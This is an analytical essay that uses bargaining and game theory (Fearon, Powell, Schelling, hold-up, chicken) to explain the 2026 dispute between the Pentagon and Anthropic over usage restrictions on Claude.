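OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal on the day of the orders against Anthropic. A refusal has much less force when another developer is ready to accept, and a developer can be ready to accept even if every developer would rather they all refused. In the game below, two developers decide separately whether to accept a government's demand to drop their usage restrictions.

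| | Developer B refuses | Developer B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer A refuses** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
| **Developer A accepts** | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If both developers refuse the government's terms, the government has no other supplier, so it accepts their restrictions and divides the work between them. If only one accepts the government's terms, it gets all the work. If both accept, they share the work on those terms. Developer A does better by accepting whether B refuses (a payoff of 8 rather than 6) or accepts (2 rather than 0), and the same is true of B. Both therefore accept and get 2 each, although they would each have got 6 if both had refused.

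Repetition can help developers sustain joint refusal. If each developer refuses for as long as the other does, a developer that accepts alone gains 2 once and then loses 4 in every later round. Joint refusal can therefore hold if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. A single large contract that settles who supplies the government for years makes later rounds less likely, which weakens the incentive to refuse.

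The game also assumes that both developers care about the restrictions, which is not true of Anthropic's rivals if Hegseth described them correctly. A company that does not object to "any lawful use" gives up nothing by agreeing to it, so its acceptance is not evidence that the government played the developers off against each other.

One reply to the argument for undercutting is that it destroys the value of every developer's promises. If a developer drops its limits as soon as a rival offers to, customers and employees have little reason to believe its other commitments. Officials might also doubt the promises made to them. Suppose this loss of trust lowers a developer's payoff by 3 whenever it accepts. Accepting alone then brings 5 instead of 8, and accepting together brings −1 instead of 2, so refusing is better whatever the other developer does.

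The reply works only if the developer that accepts bears the loss itself. If the public concludes that no AI company keeps its word, the whole industry bears the loss. If the loss of 3 is split evenly, each acceptance lowers both developers' payoffs by 1.5. Accepting alone then yields 6.5, still more than the 6 from joint refusal. If the rival accepts, accepting yields −1 and refusing yields −1.5. So both developers accept and end up worse off than with no government work at all. The reply is right about the damage, but the damage deters a developer only if customers and employees can tell companies apart and care which of them accepted.

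There is some sign that they can. Harris and Cho report a surge in public adoption of Claude after the government acted against Anthropic. But publicity alone might explain part of that surge, and the surge doesn't show that the developers who accepted the Pentagon's terms lost anything.

### A developer cannot leave its home state

Anthropic could easily replace the Pentagon's money. Its agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 0.3% of the company's revenue in the 12 months to September 2026, which thezvi puts at $35 billion. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares in November, while still excluded from defence work, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

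The US government also has legal powers over Anthropic's other customers. Within a week of the February announcement, start-ups with defence contracts were replacing Claude, and Capital Brief cited a Reuters report that Lockheed Martin would probably remove it too. The Pentagon later asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products, though Mondaq notes that contractors have no duty to remove the products unless a contracting officer directs them to in writing. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warned in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that contractors relying on Claude still faced legal risk and disruption, despite Anthropic's victory in California. A company that doesn't want separate tools for its defence and civilian work may drop Claude from both.

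On 12 June the Department of Commerce reportedly imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and it lifted them on 30 June. Anthropic estimates that its exclusion from military contracts has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but no court has assessed that estimate. In its prospectus, the company warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and could lead customers to delay purchases.

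Moving abroad would not free Anthropic from these pressures. The company has committed about $450 billion to cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, and it can't cancel most of these agreements. They include $111 billion for Google and $110 billion for Amazon, both under US jurisdiction. The company would also have to take its models with it, and the June controls suggest that the government could try to stop that.

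In the Nash split, the government can gain by lowering the developer's outside option as well as by raising its own. In the last row of the first table, the government gets 65 and the developer 35. If the government can credibly threaten to turn the developer's outside option from 20 into a loss of 20, the gain from agreement grows from 30 to 70. The government's share then rises to 85 and the developer's falls to 15. A developer can slow a handover or withhold its next model, but it has no comparable power over the government's dealings with everyone else.

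Courts can limit what the government does, but Anthropic's win in California has not restored its Pentagon work. The appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October.

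## Why can a deal fail when both sides would gain from it?

The US government can currently hurt Anthropic far more than Anthropic can hurt it. A government that expects to lose such an advantage may use it while it lasts, even if a deal would leave both sides better off. Political scientists developed this argument to explain wars. Economists developed another, called hold-up, to explain why companies avoid investments that would make them dependent on a single customer or supplier. In both cases, the two sides can fail to agree even when they are rational and well informed.

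### When one side is growing stronger

Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because war destroys lives and resources, both sides would do better to agree on its likely outcome in advance. An explanation of a war must therefore show why the two sides couldn't agree on something better, as well as why somebody expected to gain from fighting. One of Fearon's answers is that a state that is growing stronger cannot commit itself not to use its strength later.

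Suppose a government and a developer can share benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. If the government acts against the developer now, it can secure 70% of the benefits in both periods, or 14, but it loses 2 in the process. It ends up with 12 and the developer with 6. If the government waits, the developer will become strong enough to keep 9 of the second period's 10, which leaves the government 1.

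The most the developer can offer today is all of the first 10. The government would then get 11 in total, so it acts and takes 12. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave the government 10 now and 3 later, because the government would get 13 instead of 12 and the developer 7 instead of 6. The developer would gladly promise the 3, but the government knows that when the second period comes, the developer will have to give only 1.

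If the government would still get 3 in the second period after waiting, it can get up to 13 that way and has no reason to act. If acting reduced the government's payoff by 4 instead of 2, for example because the courts might block the action, it would get only 10 by acting and would wait in both cases.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general condition. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than the amount that a deal would save:

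D₂ − D₁ > B − (G + D₁)

B is the total value of the benefits (20), and G is what the government can secure by acting now (12). D₁ is what the developer gets if the government acts (6), and D₂ is what the developer can secure if the government waits (9). The deal fails because the shift in power (D₂ − D₁) is 3, while a deal would save only 2 (B − G − D₁). When waiting leaves the government 3, D₂ is 7, the shift is only 1, and a deal is possible. Powell also multiplies D₂ by a discount factor because people usually value later benefits less, but the example leaves this out.

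The result depends on four assumptions:

- Neither side can bind itself to a future division of the benefits.
- Each side can use its power to lock in a share of them.
- Using that power destroys some of the benefits.
- The share that each side can lock in changes over time.

Wars between states meet the first condition because no higher authority can enforce the states' agreements. But Powell also mentions that one Congress cannot bind another, so the argument can apply inside a country with working courts. The second condition fits less well because a developer has nothing like the government's power to lock in a share by force, and in the example only the government can act.

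The example also assumes that the developer can't use other money to pay in advance. If it added 2 from its savings to the first 10, the government would get 13 by waiting, and the developer would still end up with 7. A rich developer could therefore avoid the breakdown if the government wanted money, but would find this harder if the government wanted control over how it uses the models.

In this model, a deal can fail even if neither side has bad intentions. Fearon stresses that a declining state may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. A government could likewise act against a developer because it expected worse terms next time, even if it didn't fear sabotage or a coup. The developer might prevent this by giving up some of its future strength. For example, if it let the government keep the current AI model permanently,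 and this raised the government's second-period share from 1 to 3, the government would no longer have a reason to act.

Some concessions themselves shift the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. Powell explains that if each concession changes the balance only slightly, the two sides can keep adjusting the terms without fighting. A breakdown is more likely when one concession would change the balance a lot at once. For a developer, handing over its model weights might be such a concession, while dropping one usage restriction probably wouldn't be.

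Powell also describes a reason to act that doesn't require a shift in power. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. Suppose our government can expect 7 in each period but must spend 2 of that guarding against the developer, by testing every new model and keeping a fallback ready. It then gets 10 by waiting and 12 by acting, provided acting makes guarding unnecessary.

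### What could a government do to a company?

In the war models, a state acts by attacking. A government has more choices when it deals with a company. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three ways a US national AI project could begin: nationalising developers, forming a public-private partnership and setting up a separate government project. The table adds measures that the US government has threatened or used.

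| Action | What it could secure | What it could destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalising the developer | The models, the computing contracts and the right to appoint managers | The staff's effort and private investment |
| Compelling the developer to supply its model | The existing model without the restrictions | Willing help with later models |
| Controlling exports | A say over which foreigners get the models | Foreign revenue that would pay for research |
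| Excluding the developer and using its rivals | Less dependence on this developer | The benefits of its models, and the cost of switching |
| Starting a government project | Models that no company can withhold | Money and time, if companies stay ahead |

The supply-chain-risk designation fits the model only loosely, because it secured no share of Anthropic's future work for the Pentagon. It did push the department to stop relying on Claude before building even more of its operations around it. If officials thought each further year of use would make Anthropic harder to refuse, they had a reason to act early. Seizing the company would fit the model much better, but nobody has done that.

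### Is power shifting towards developers?

Developers would be gaining power over governments if governments needed longer and longer to replace a model, if the leading developer pulled further ahead of its rivals, or if the gap grew between the models a developer uses internally and those it sells. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on companies' internal models, warns that developers may acquire abilities once associated with states, such as sophisticated intelligence analysis and advanced cyberweapons. Governments might also come to depend on advanced AI for critical operations.

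Some evidence from 2026 suggests that the Pentagon depended on Anthropic. US forces used Claude in the war with Iran, and Pentagon employees reportedly kept using Anthropic's Mythos models throughout the dispute. But the Pentagon also signed up eight other suppliers within about two months and says it finished replacing Claude in a little over seven months. For most of its work, it seems to have become less dependent on Anthropic during the year.

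*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives other reasons to doubt that developers are becoming the stronger party. It cites a leaked 2023 Google memo, according to which frontier developers had "no moat", meaning that nothing fundamental stopped a rival from overtaking the leader. Most of these companies also carry more debt relative to their income than most other industries would accept, and the US government extended export controls to advanced models in June. The memo is too old to be good evidence about the present market, but the export controls show that a developer can have a model in high demand and still need its government's permission to sell it.

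The reason a deal fails may differ from country to country. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes access to frontier models as a privilege granted by the state where the developer is based. A state with no frontier developer of its own can't act early by seizing one or stopping its exports. Its main worry is that it will build its services around a foreign model and then have to accept whatever terms come next.

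A shift in power towards developers can cause a breakdown only if it is larger than the saving from a deal and comes before the two sides can adjust their terms. If a government loses a little power each year, it can keep renegotiating.

### Hold-up

Hold-up can stop a deal even if nobody's overall power changes. Suppose a developer would have to spend 6 to adapt its model for a government's secure networks. The adapted version is worth 10 to that government and nothing to anyone else, so together they could gain 4. But once the developer has spent the 6, it can't get the money back, and the government can reopen the price. If they then split the 10 evenly, the developer gets 5 and loses 1. The developer foresees this, so it doesn't adapt the model.

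If a second buyer would pay 4 for the adapted version, the Nash rule would give the developer 7, for a profit of 1. Any alternative worth more than 2 would be enough for the developer to make a profit. Without a second buyer, the government could pay 2 in advance, leaving the developer with a profit of 1 and itself with 3.

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) uses the example of a printing press. Its owner installs it for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 for the press and $1,500 for running it. The next-best customer would pay $3,500. Once the press is installed, the publisher can cut its payment by almost $2,000 a day, and the owner will still do better by accepting than by leaving. This hold-up can happen even if the owner had many possible customers before installing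 the press.

The owner can hold up the publisher too. A newspaper that can't find another press by tomorrow might have to pay for invented breakdowns or "unusually high" maintenance. Even a clear contract may not protect the newspaper, because it can't wait for a lawsuit to end. Klein and colleagues expect such publishers to pay for standby facilities they wouldn't otherwise need, and both sides to avoid equipment that ties them to one partner.

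Governments can be on either side of this problem. Suppose an agency spends 6 on connecting one model to its databases, certifying the system and training its staff. The system is then worth 10 to the agency, but the agency can't reuse that work with another model. If the developer then raises its price or narrows the permitted uses until the agency keeps only half the value, the agency gets 5 for the 6 it spent. An agency that expects this will either stay away or build something less useful that works with several models.

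Wei and Shu note that guidance for public buyers increasingly recommends control over model versions, a right to return to an earlier version and tests before each update. These measures would make sudden changes less harmful, but Wei and Shu don't think they remove the underlying dependence.

The Pentagon and Anthropic could each accuse the other of hold-up. Anthropic had built Claude Gov for national security customers before the Pentagon demanded that it drop its restrictions, and the Pentagon had built work around Claude before Anthropic refused. The Pentagon's conduct fits the definition slightly better, because it wanted new terms while Anthropic was defending limits that had been there from the start. But the demand arose in talks about a new platform, where a buyer may reasonably ask for different terms. Pentagon work was also a tiny part of Anthropic's business, so the company did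 not depend on it the way a press owner depends on a single good customer.

### Why a contract can't list every use

Hart (2017), in his Nobel lecture *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, explains why writing down all the terms before anybody spends money often fails to prevent hold-up. In his example, a power plant built next to a coal mine signs a long contract for coal. Ten years later, the coal's ash content turns out to matter a great deal, but the contract doesn't mention it. The mine can supply high-ash coal, which is cheaper to dig, and charge the plant heavily for anything better.

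A contract is incomplete when it doesn't settle what the parties must do in every situation that might arise. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, say that the owner of an asset decides how it is used in situations the contract doesn't cover. They call this the owner's residual rights of control. If a publisher wants a second print run and the contract covers only the first, the owner of the press decides whether to print it.

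The problem is much worse for a general-purpose AI model than for coal. Suppose twenty yes-or-no facts bear on whether a use is acceptable, such as whether the target is a person, whether the data came from Americans and whether an officer approves each action. They can combine in more than a million ways (2²⁰). Each new model may also do things nobody foresaw when the parties signed.

Negotiators can avoid a long list by using broad categories, but they then have to agree on where each category ends. For example, a ban on fully autonomous weapons doesn't settle the case of the warship and the incoming drones. So the parties bargain over who decides the cases they haven't foreseen. An "any lawful use" term leaves most of those decisions to the government, while a list of permitted uses leaves them to the developer. Anthropic's final offer left everything outside two categories to the Pentagon,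 so it was closer to the Pentagon's position than to a list of permitted uses. But Anthropic would still have decided how to train the next model, which no contract can fully describe in advance.

Chuck Flint, who runs the advocacy group Coalition for Affordability and Prosperity, argued in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic dispute proves sovereign AI is next economic battleground* (2026) that the parties should have settled the disputed terms before signing the first contract. But the two restrictions were in the terms from the beginning, and better drafting wouldn't necessarily have stopped the Pentagon from later wanting to change them. Flint's suggestion that contracts should specify how to resolve disputes is more useful, because the parties can agree on a procedure without foreseeing every use.

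Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole took that idea further. They showed that, in theory, a contract can set up a game in which both sides find it best to tell the truth later about things the contract couldn't specify. In Hart's version, the mine states its costs and the plant may challenge the figure. If it does, the mine must decide whether to sell at a price that would be profitable only if it had lied, and whoever turns out to be wrong pays a large fine. Hart knows of no real contract that works this way, and he thinks people aren't rational enough for such schemes.

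An advance payment has a related weakness, because it solves hold-up only if the government can check what the developer does with the money. Suppose the developer can choose between a full adaptation, which costs 6 and is worth 10, and a superficial one, which costs 1 and is worth 4. If the government pays 2 in advance and the two sides later split the value evenly, the developer gains 1 from the full version and 3 from the superficial one. Unless the contract distinguishes the two in terms the government can check, the developer will deliver the superficial version.

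### How well do borrowed models fit?

These results come from the study of war and industry. We found no formal model of a government bargaining with a frontier AI developer. Patell and Guest adapt Powell's work to powerful AI, but both of their players are states. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* also deals with states, and applies Fearon's ideas informally.

The closest formal work on AI does not cover governments. Xie (2026), in *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms*, studies companies that build AI agents for a platform whose owner can raise its fees once the companies have invested. Xie suggests letting the companies take their configurations and performance records to another platform, rather than fixing the fee, because some later price changes are sensible. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026),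 AI agents play the buyer and the seller in a hold-up game.

Unlike a rival state or an ordinary customer, a government can change the law under which it signed the contract. Klein and colleagues called the relevance of hold-up to private investment in politically unstable countries "painfully obvious".

The shifting-power model matches one important feature of the Pentagon dispute, which is that the government acted and justified the designation mainly by what Anthropic might do later. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that in Fearon's and Powell's models the rising side wants to keep the peace so that it can go on growing stronger. Anthropic did offer to drop most of its restrictions and to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost while the Pentagon found a replacement.

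But in the model, a developer makes the concession if doing so would stop the government from acting. In February, officials behaved as if a signature would be enough, and Anthropic refused to sign. If a signature really would have been enough, something other than shifting power caused the breakdown. The model fits much better if officials really feared the secret alteration that the government's lawyers later described, because no concession on terms could have removed that fear.

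Hold-up explains caution before an investment better than it explains a dispute afterwards. Grossman and Hart assume that the two sides know the same facts and can renegotiate without cost, so they always reach an efficient deal. The harm comes from investing too little at the start. Hart says that Oliver Williamson, another founder of this field, was more concerned with bargaining that goes wrong after the investment. Williamson's version is closer to what happened in February. Hold-up may have a larger effect on what the Pentagon and its suppliers build next than it had in February.

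### Other explanations for a breakdown

Private information can also stop a deal. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to the government, which knows only that the developer's lowest acceptable price is equally likely to be 3 or 7. If the government offers 7, the developer always accepts and the government gains 3. If it offers 3, the developer accepts half the time and the government gains 3.5 on average. The government therefore offers 3, and half the time there is no deal. Asking the developer for its lowest price doesn't help, because a developer that would accept 3 has an incentive to say 7.

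Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave his country even odds of winning. Japan had better intelligence but couldn't prove its strength without giving away its plans. The Pentagon and Anthropic could have made similar mistakes about how long it would take to replace Claude, or about whether the other side was bluffing.

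If that were the whole explanation, the two sides should have come closer to a deal as they learned more. To some extent they did. Michael wrote on 4 March that they were "very close", but by then the President had given his order and Hegseth had signed the determination. Powell's broader objection to explanations of this kind is that people sometimes learn exactly what the other side wants and decide they can't accept it. In the 1930s, for example, Britain became more willing to fight as it became surer of what Hitler wanted.

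Domestic politics could explain why the orders came so quickly. Fearon deliberately treats each state as a single decision-maker, but Powell also considers leaders who may lose office. Suppose a settlement is worth 10 to the government and a fight is worth 6, and an official gets that value only if he keeps his post. If he has a 50% chance of keeping it after settling and a 90% chance after fighting, he expects 5 from the settlement and 5.4 from the fight. So he chooses to fight, which leaves the government 4 worse off than settling.

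The California judge's conclusion that the government was punishing Anthropic for public criticism would fit this account, though the government denies doing so. Anthropic's leaders also had an audience, and they knew that some customers and employees would dislike a retreat. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that Claude rose to the top of the App Store as OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, though nobody at Anthropic could have counted on that.

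Perhaps the two sides wanted incompatible things. *Pathways to AGI* treats Anthropic's refusal as a test of its founding commitments, which the company kept at considerable commercial cost. Suppose an unrestricted model is worth 4 more to the government than a restricted one, but Anthropic considers the extra uses so wrong that it would need to be paid 9 to allow them. Then no payment would make both sides willing to drop the restrictions. They could still sign a deal that keeps the restrictions, as they did in 2025, unless the government would rather have no deal than accept any limit set by a company. Hegseth's January policy moved the Pentagon towards that position.

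Fearon doubts that states often deadlock over things they can't divide, since they can usually trade one issue for another. Powell adds that two sides could draw lots for such a thing, if each could trust the other to honour the result. Drawing lots works better for territory than for moral objections, because a company that thinks a form of surveillance violates basic rights is unlikely to accept a coin toss over it.

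The two sides may have failed to agree on Anthropic's two exceptions for different reasons. Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability, so they could in principle have agreed on a test that a model would have to pass, but no such test could have settled its objection to mass domestic surveillance.

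## When does a threat or a deadline work?

The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic on 24 February failed in its immediate purpose, because the Pentagon wanted Claude without the restrictions and ended up having to replace it. Bargaining theory gives several reasons a threat can fail even when the side making it is much stronger.

### Giving up the freedom to yield

In bargaining, Schelling writes, "weakness is often strength". A party that can't back down leaves the other side to choose between conceding and getting no deal. For example, union leaders who expect an offer of $1.60 may persuade their members that management could pay $2. Management then knows that the leaders would risk their own posts by settling for much less. Schelling compares the opponent's position with that of the party who has the "last clear chance" in law, the one still able to prevent an accident when the other no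 longer can.

Committing to an offer in order to force the other side to accept it fails when both sides do it. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter and whose signed offers are absolutely binding. If each signs an offer before the other's letter arrives, neither can accept the other's terms.

Game theorists call this kind of contest chicken, after two drivers who speed towards each other to see who will swerve. The payoffs below are invented.

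| | Government yields | Government holds out |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer yields** | Both get 3 | Developer gets 1, government gets 5 |
| **Developer holds out** | Developer gets 5, government gets 1 | Both get 0 |

If a side is sure the other will hold out, it does better to yield and get 1 than to hold out and get 0. The first side to commit visibly to holding out therefore gets 5. If neither can go first, each has to guess. Let p be the chance that the other side holds out. Yielding then brings 3(1 − p) + p on average and holding out brings 5(1 − p), which are equal when p is 2/3. So there is an equilibrium in which each side holds out with probability 2/3, and talks break down four times in nine (2/3 × 2/3). Each side gets 1.67 on average, less than the 3 each would get if both yielded.

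### When both sides try to commit

Real commitments are rarely absolute. Crawford (1982) studied negotiators who make demands without knowing how much the other side would lose by backing down. According to Dutta's summary of the result in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2012), talks can fail, and every equilibrium includes some risk of failure if large losses are unlikely. A likely reason is that a tough demand looks like a good bet against someone who would probably lose little by backing down, but occasionally both sides make that bet and neither can back down.

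In 2008 the economists Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen modelled bargaining in which attempts to commit sometimes fail. Suppose two sides are sharing 10, and each can try to commit itself to taking everything. An attempt succeeds two times in three. If only one side succeeds, it takes all 10. If neither succeeds, they split the 10 evenly, and if both succeed, they get nothing.

If the other side tries to commit, a side that doesn't try gets 5 a third of the time, or 1.67 on average, while a side that also tries averages 2.78. If the other side doesn't try, trying brings an average of 8.33 instead of 5. Both sides therefore try, and talks break down four times in nine. The chance of a breakdown is the square of the chance that an attempt succeeds, so more reliable commitments make breakdowns more likely. At 90% reliability, 81% of talks fail.

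A side can also demand so much that its opponent has no reason to back down. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta 2023) models negotiators who lose more by backing down the further they have to move. Suppose a developer has demanded 6 out of 10 and loses 1 in face for each unit it gives up. If the government demands 5, the developer can accept the remaining 5, lose 1 in face, and end with 4. If the government demands 8, the developer would get 2 but lose 4 in face, ending with −2, so it prefers no deal. The same is true of any demand above 7, so the government can sometimes get more by demanding less.

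### Stubborn opponents and final deadlines

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) adds the possibility that the other side will never take less than it has demanded. Negotiators who would accept less then have a reason to pretend they wouldn't. The result is a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in.

Suppose each side demands 7 out of 10, so giving in leaves it with 3, and each week's delay reduces whatever it finally gets by 4%. A side that waits a week before giving in loses 0.12, but it gains 4 if the opponent gives in first. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the opponent has at least a 3% chance of giving in that week (0.12 ÷ 4), and in equilibrium each side gives in at exactly this rate. Each week that passes without either side giving in makes both look more likely to be truly stubborn.

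The side with the weaker reputation for stubbornness must sometimes give in at the start to make up the difference. If the developer has a 20% chance of being stubborn and the government 10%, the government gives in at once half the time. Otherwise both sides wait, and 27% of talks are still unresolved after ten weeks. Abreu and Gul show that the delay disappears as true stubbornness becomes very rare. In laboratory tests of the model, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023), in *Bargaining and reputation*, found that people imitated the stubborn types the experiment had introduced.

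If a deadline means talks really end tonight, the developer gets 3 by giving in and 7 by holding out, but it gets the 7 only if the government gives in tonight. Holding out is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of that is at least 43%, whereas a 3% chance each week was enough without the deadline. *'Take it or Leave it' Offers* finds that a side gains bargaining power when it can influence the deadline, provided the other side thinks its threat to leave may be real.

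The Pentagon's deadline was less final than it sounded. R Street's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem* cites an Axios report that Emil Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal while Hegseth was announcing the designation online. Michael was still sending drafts five days later. If Anthropic's leaders expected talks to continue, they had less reason to give in by the deadline. President Trump also acted before the deadline, which denied Anthropic a last chance to accept, although the company had already refused in public.

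Anthropic could also go to court. Ekmekci and Zhang (2024), in *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities*, study ultimatums in disputes that an outsider such as a judge can settle. In their model, negotiators with a justified claim issue an ultimatum whenever they can, and some with a weak claim bluff. Being able to issue an ultimatum can hurt a negotiator, because not issuing one looks like weakness. The model only partly fits the February dispute, because the Pentagon issued the ultimatum but Anthropic went to court. Still, the prospect of winning in court made refusal less frightening for Anthropic. Anthropic lost in the appeals court, and on 18 November the government asked that court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

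### What made each side's position costly to abandon?

Anthropic's staff and customers were probably its strongest source of commitment. Shortly before the deadline, thezvi argued in *Anthropic and the Department of War* (2026) that the company had built its brand on responsible AI and could lose "a very large fraction of its employees" if it gave in. He compared the company to a driver in a game of chicken who has thrown the steering wheel out of the window. He was sympathetic to Anthropic, and nobody knows how many people would have left. But a company whose value depends on its researchers would have to take even a modest risk of losing them seriously.

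Stating its position as a principle also helped Anthropic. Schelling observes that negotiators can defend a principle more convincingly than a number, because they can always move a number slightly. "No mass surveillance of Americans" is easier to hold to than a limit of, say, 500 searches a month.

Anthropic had also adopted its two restrictions long before the threat. Schelling warns that threatening someone who is already committed can't change their choice and only makes the damage certain. The Pentagon may not have seen Anthropic as fully committed, since the company had agreed to drop its other restrictions and Amodei publicly refused only two days after the ultimatum.

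Hegseth's January memorandum had made it harder for the Pentagon to back down, because it required an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract. Schelling writes that a negotiator with many other deals to make has a standard argument, "If I did it for you I'd have to do it for everyone else". The Pentagon was also dealing with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and any of them could have asked for whatever Anthropic got. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official quoted by thezvi, thought the Pentagon also saw its demand as a matter of principle.

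Publicity made both Anthropic and the Pentagon less willing to compromise. daveshap (2026), in *Anthropic has played the game, and lost*, says the company "confused having principles with having cards" and should have negotiated a compromise quietly. Schelling's essay gives this some support, because negotiators can't stake their reputations on offers the public never sees, so two sides who fear a stalemate may agree to keep their talks secret. But Anthropic could not have kept these talks secret on its own. Before the ultimatum, a senior Pentagon official told Axios that the department would make the company "pay a price for forcing our hand like this".

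### Did the two threats weaken each other?

Ball listed three things the Pentagon could do: cancel the contract, designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude. He thought cancellation was obviously best. It was also the easiest threat to believe, because carrying it out would have harmed the Pentagon least. But the contract was such a small part of Anthropic's revenue that losing it would hardly have hurt the company. The other two threats were large enough to matter but harder to believe.

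In the chicken game, a developer that yields to a firm government gets a payoff of 1. If losing staff and customers over the decision reduces that payoff by 4, the developer is left with −3 and would rather have no deal, which is worth 0. The government then needs a threat. Suppose exclusion would leave the developer with −5. The developer yields if it thinks the chance of being excluded for refusing is above three in five.

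The government could also threaten to compel supply. Compulsion might leave the developer with only −1, because staff and customers would blame it less for losing its restrictions than for agreeing to drop them. If the government is certain either to exclude the developer or to compel supply, and the two are equally likely, refusing brings −3 on average, the same as yielding. Refusing would bring −5 if exclusion were certain, so adding the milder threat reduces the pressure on the developer to yield.

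A second threat can also help. If there were a 40% chance that the government would exclude the developer, and it would otherwise do nothing, refusing would give the developer an expected payoff of −2. Adding a 40% chance of compulsion where the government would have done nothing lowers that to −2.4. The effect depends on whether compulsion would replace exclusion or doing nothing.

Some evidence from that week suggests that observers saw the Defense Production Act threat as a replacement for the designation. Once officials had raised the Act, thezvi thought the Pentagon had probably "wisely moved on" from the designation. He reported that prediction markets put the chance of a designation at 16%, of compulsion at 23% and of Anthropic complying at 14%. With those odds and the payoffs above, the developer loses about 1 by refusing and 3 by yielding. Anthropic's leaders may have judged the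 odds differently.

R Street, like Amodei, argues that the two threats contradicted each other. But the Pentagon weakened its bargaining position more by calling Claude indispensable, which made excluding Anthropic look difficult. The official who spoke to Axios admitted that disentangling the department from Claude would be an "enormous pain". The six-month phase-out reduced this problem, because it let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic but keep using Claude while it found replacements. The threat might have been more believable if officials had explained that plan clearly on 24 February.

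The government carried out its threat to exclude Anthropic, so it was not bluffing. Anthropic's leaders may have believed the threat and refused anyway because they thought giving in would be worse. In that case, a clearer threat would not have helped, and only a smaller demand could have produced a deal.

### Making an example of one supplier

Punishing Anthropic could still have benefited the government if it made other suppliers more compliant. Schelling explains that a threatener may carry out a threat that also hurts itself because doing so makes its later threats more credible. thezvi cites a report that the Pentagon hoped its negotiations with Anthropic would force OpenAI, Google and xAI to accept "all lawful use" too. According to Freedom Bunker, the California judge found in August that the designation reflected a "desire to make a public example" of the company. The government denies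 retaliating.

Suppose the government loses 3 by punishing a supplier, and the punishment makes each of the eight other suppliers 10 percentage points more likely to accept unrestricted terms. If each acceptance is worth 4 to the government, the expected gain is 3.2, slightly more than the loss. If four of the eight would have accepted anyway, the expected gain falls to 1.6, and the punishment leaves the government worse off.

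The later contracts are weaker evidence of deterrence than they seem. Eight other companies had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified systems by 1 May, so the punishment didn't drive suppliers away. But daveshap notes that xAI had signed days before the ultimatum, and R Street says OpenAI and Google were already close to deploying on classified systems. At least some of these companies would probably have signed without seeing another company punished.

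OpenAI's contract is even harder to explain as a success for deterrence. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on the evening of 27 February that the Pentagon had agreed to limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. R Street and daveshap both treat these as essentially the limits Anthropic had wanted. If they are right, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for demanding terms it gave OpenAI a few hours later.

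The limits may have differed, though. R Street describes a ban on autonomous weapons, while daveshap describes a rule that humans remain responsible for the use of force. A commander could be responsible for a weapon without approving each shot, so the second version would allow more. The surveillance limits could also differ. According to Axios, the deal Michael offered Anthropic would have let the government analyse Americans' location, web-browsing and financial data. A ban on "mass surveillance" means little until the parties agree whether it covers data that agencies can legally buy.

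daveshap draws a different lesson, that the government was punishing public defiance more than the restrictions themselves. On this account, other developers have learned to ask for limits quietly. Schelling points out that a negotiator's reputation may depend less on the final terms than on how firmly it seemed to stick to its opening position. The Pentagon could therefore grant OpenAI some limits and still look firm, provided that it could describe them as consistent with its own policy.

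Michael has since linked the designation directly to contract terms. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic was a risk because "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do". He said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic describes. Another developer could reasonably conclude that strict terms might get it excluded, even if it never criticised the government in public.

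Fear of exclusion may also make suppliers less useful. R Street expects AI companies to invest less in government work and spend more on winning political favour. If each of the eight suppliers in the example held back work worth 0.1, the government's gain would drop from 3.2 to 2.4, less than the punishment cost. *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (Pei and Vairo, 2023) finds a related effect in theory. When buyers and sellers can both build reputations for stubbornness, a seller may pass up a cost-saving technology because it expects the buyer to take the savings. This happens only when the technology's benefits are large. A developer might likewise choose not to look for a cheaper way to run its models on secure networks, and the Pentagon could not easily tell what it had lost.

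## What changes when the deal or the government lasts for a fixed term?

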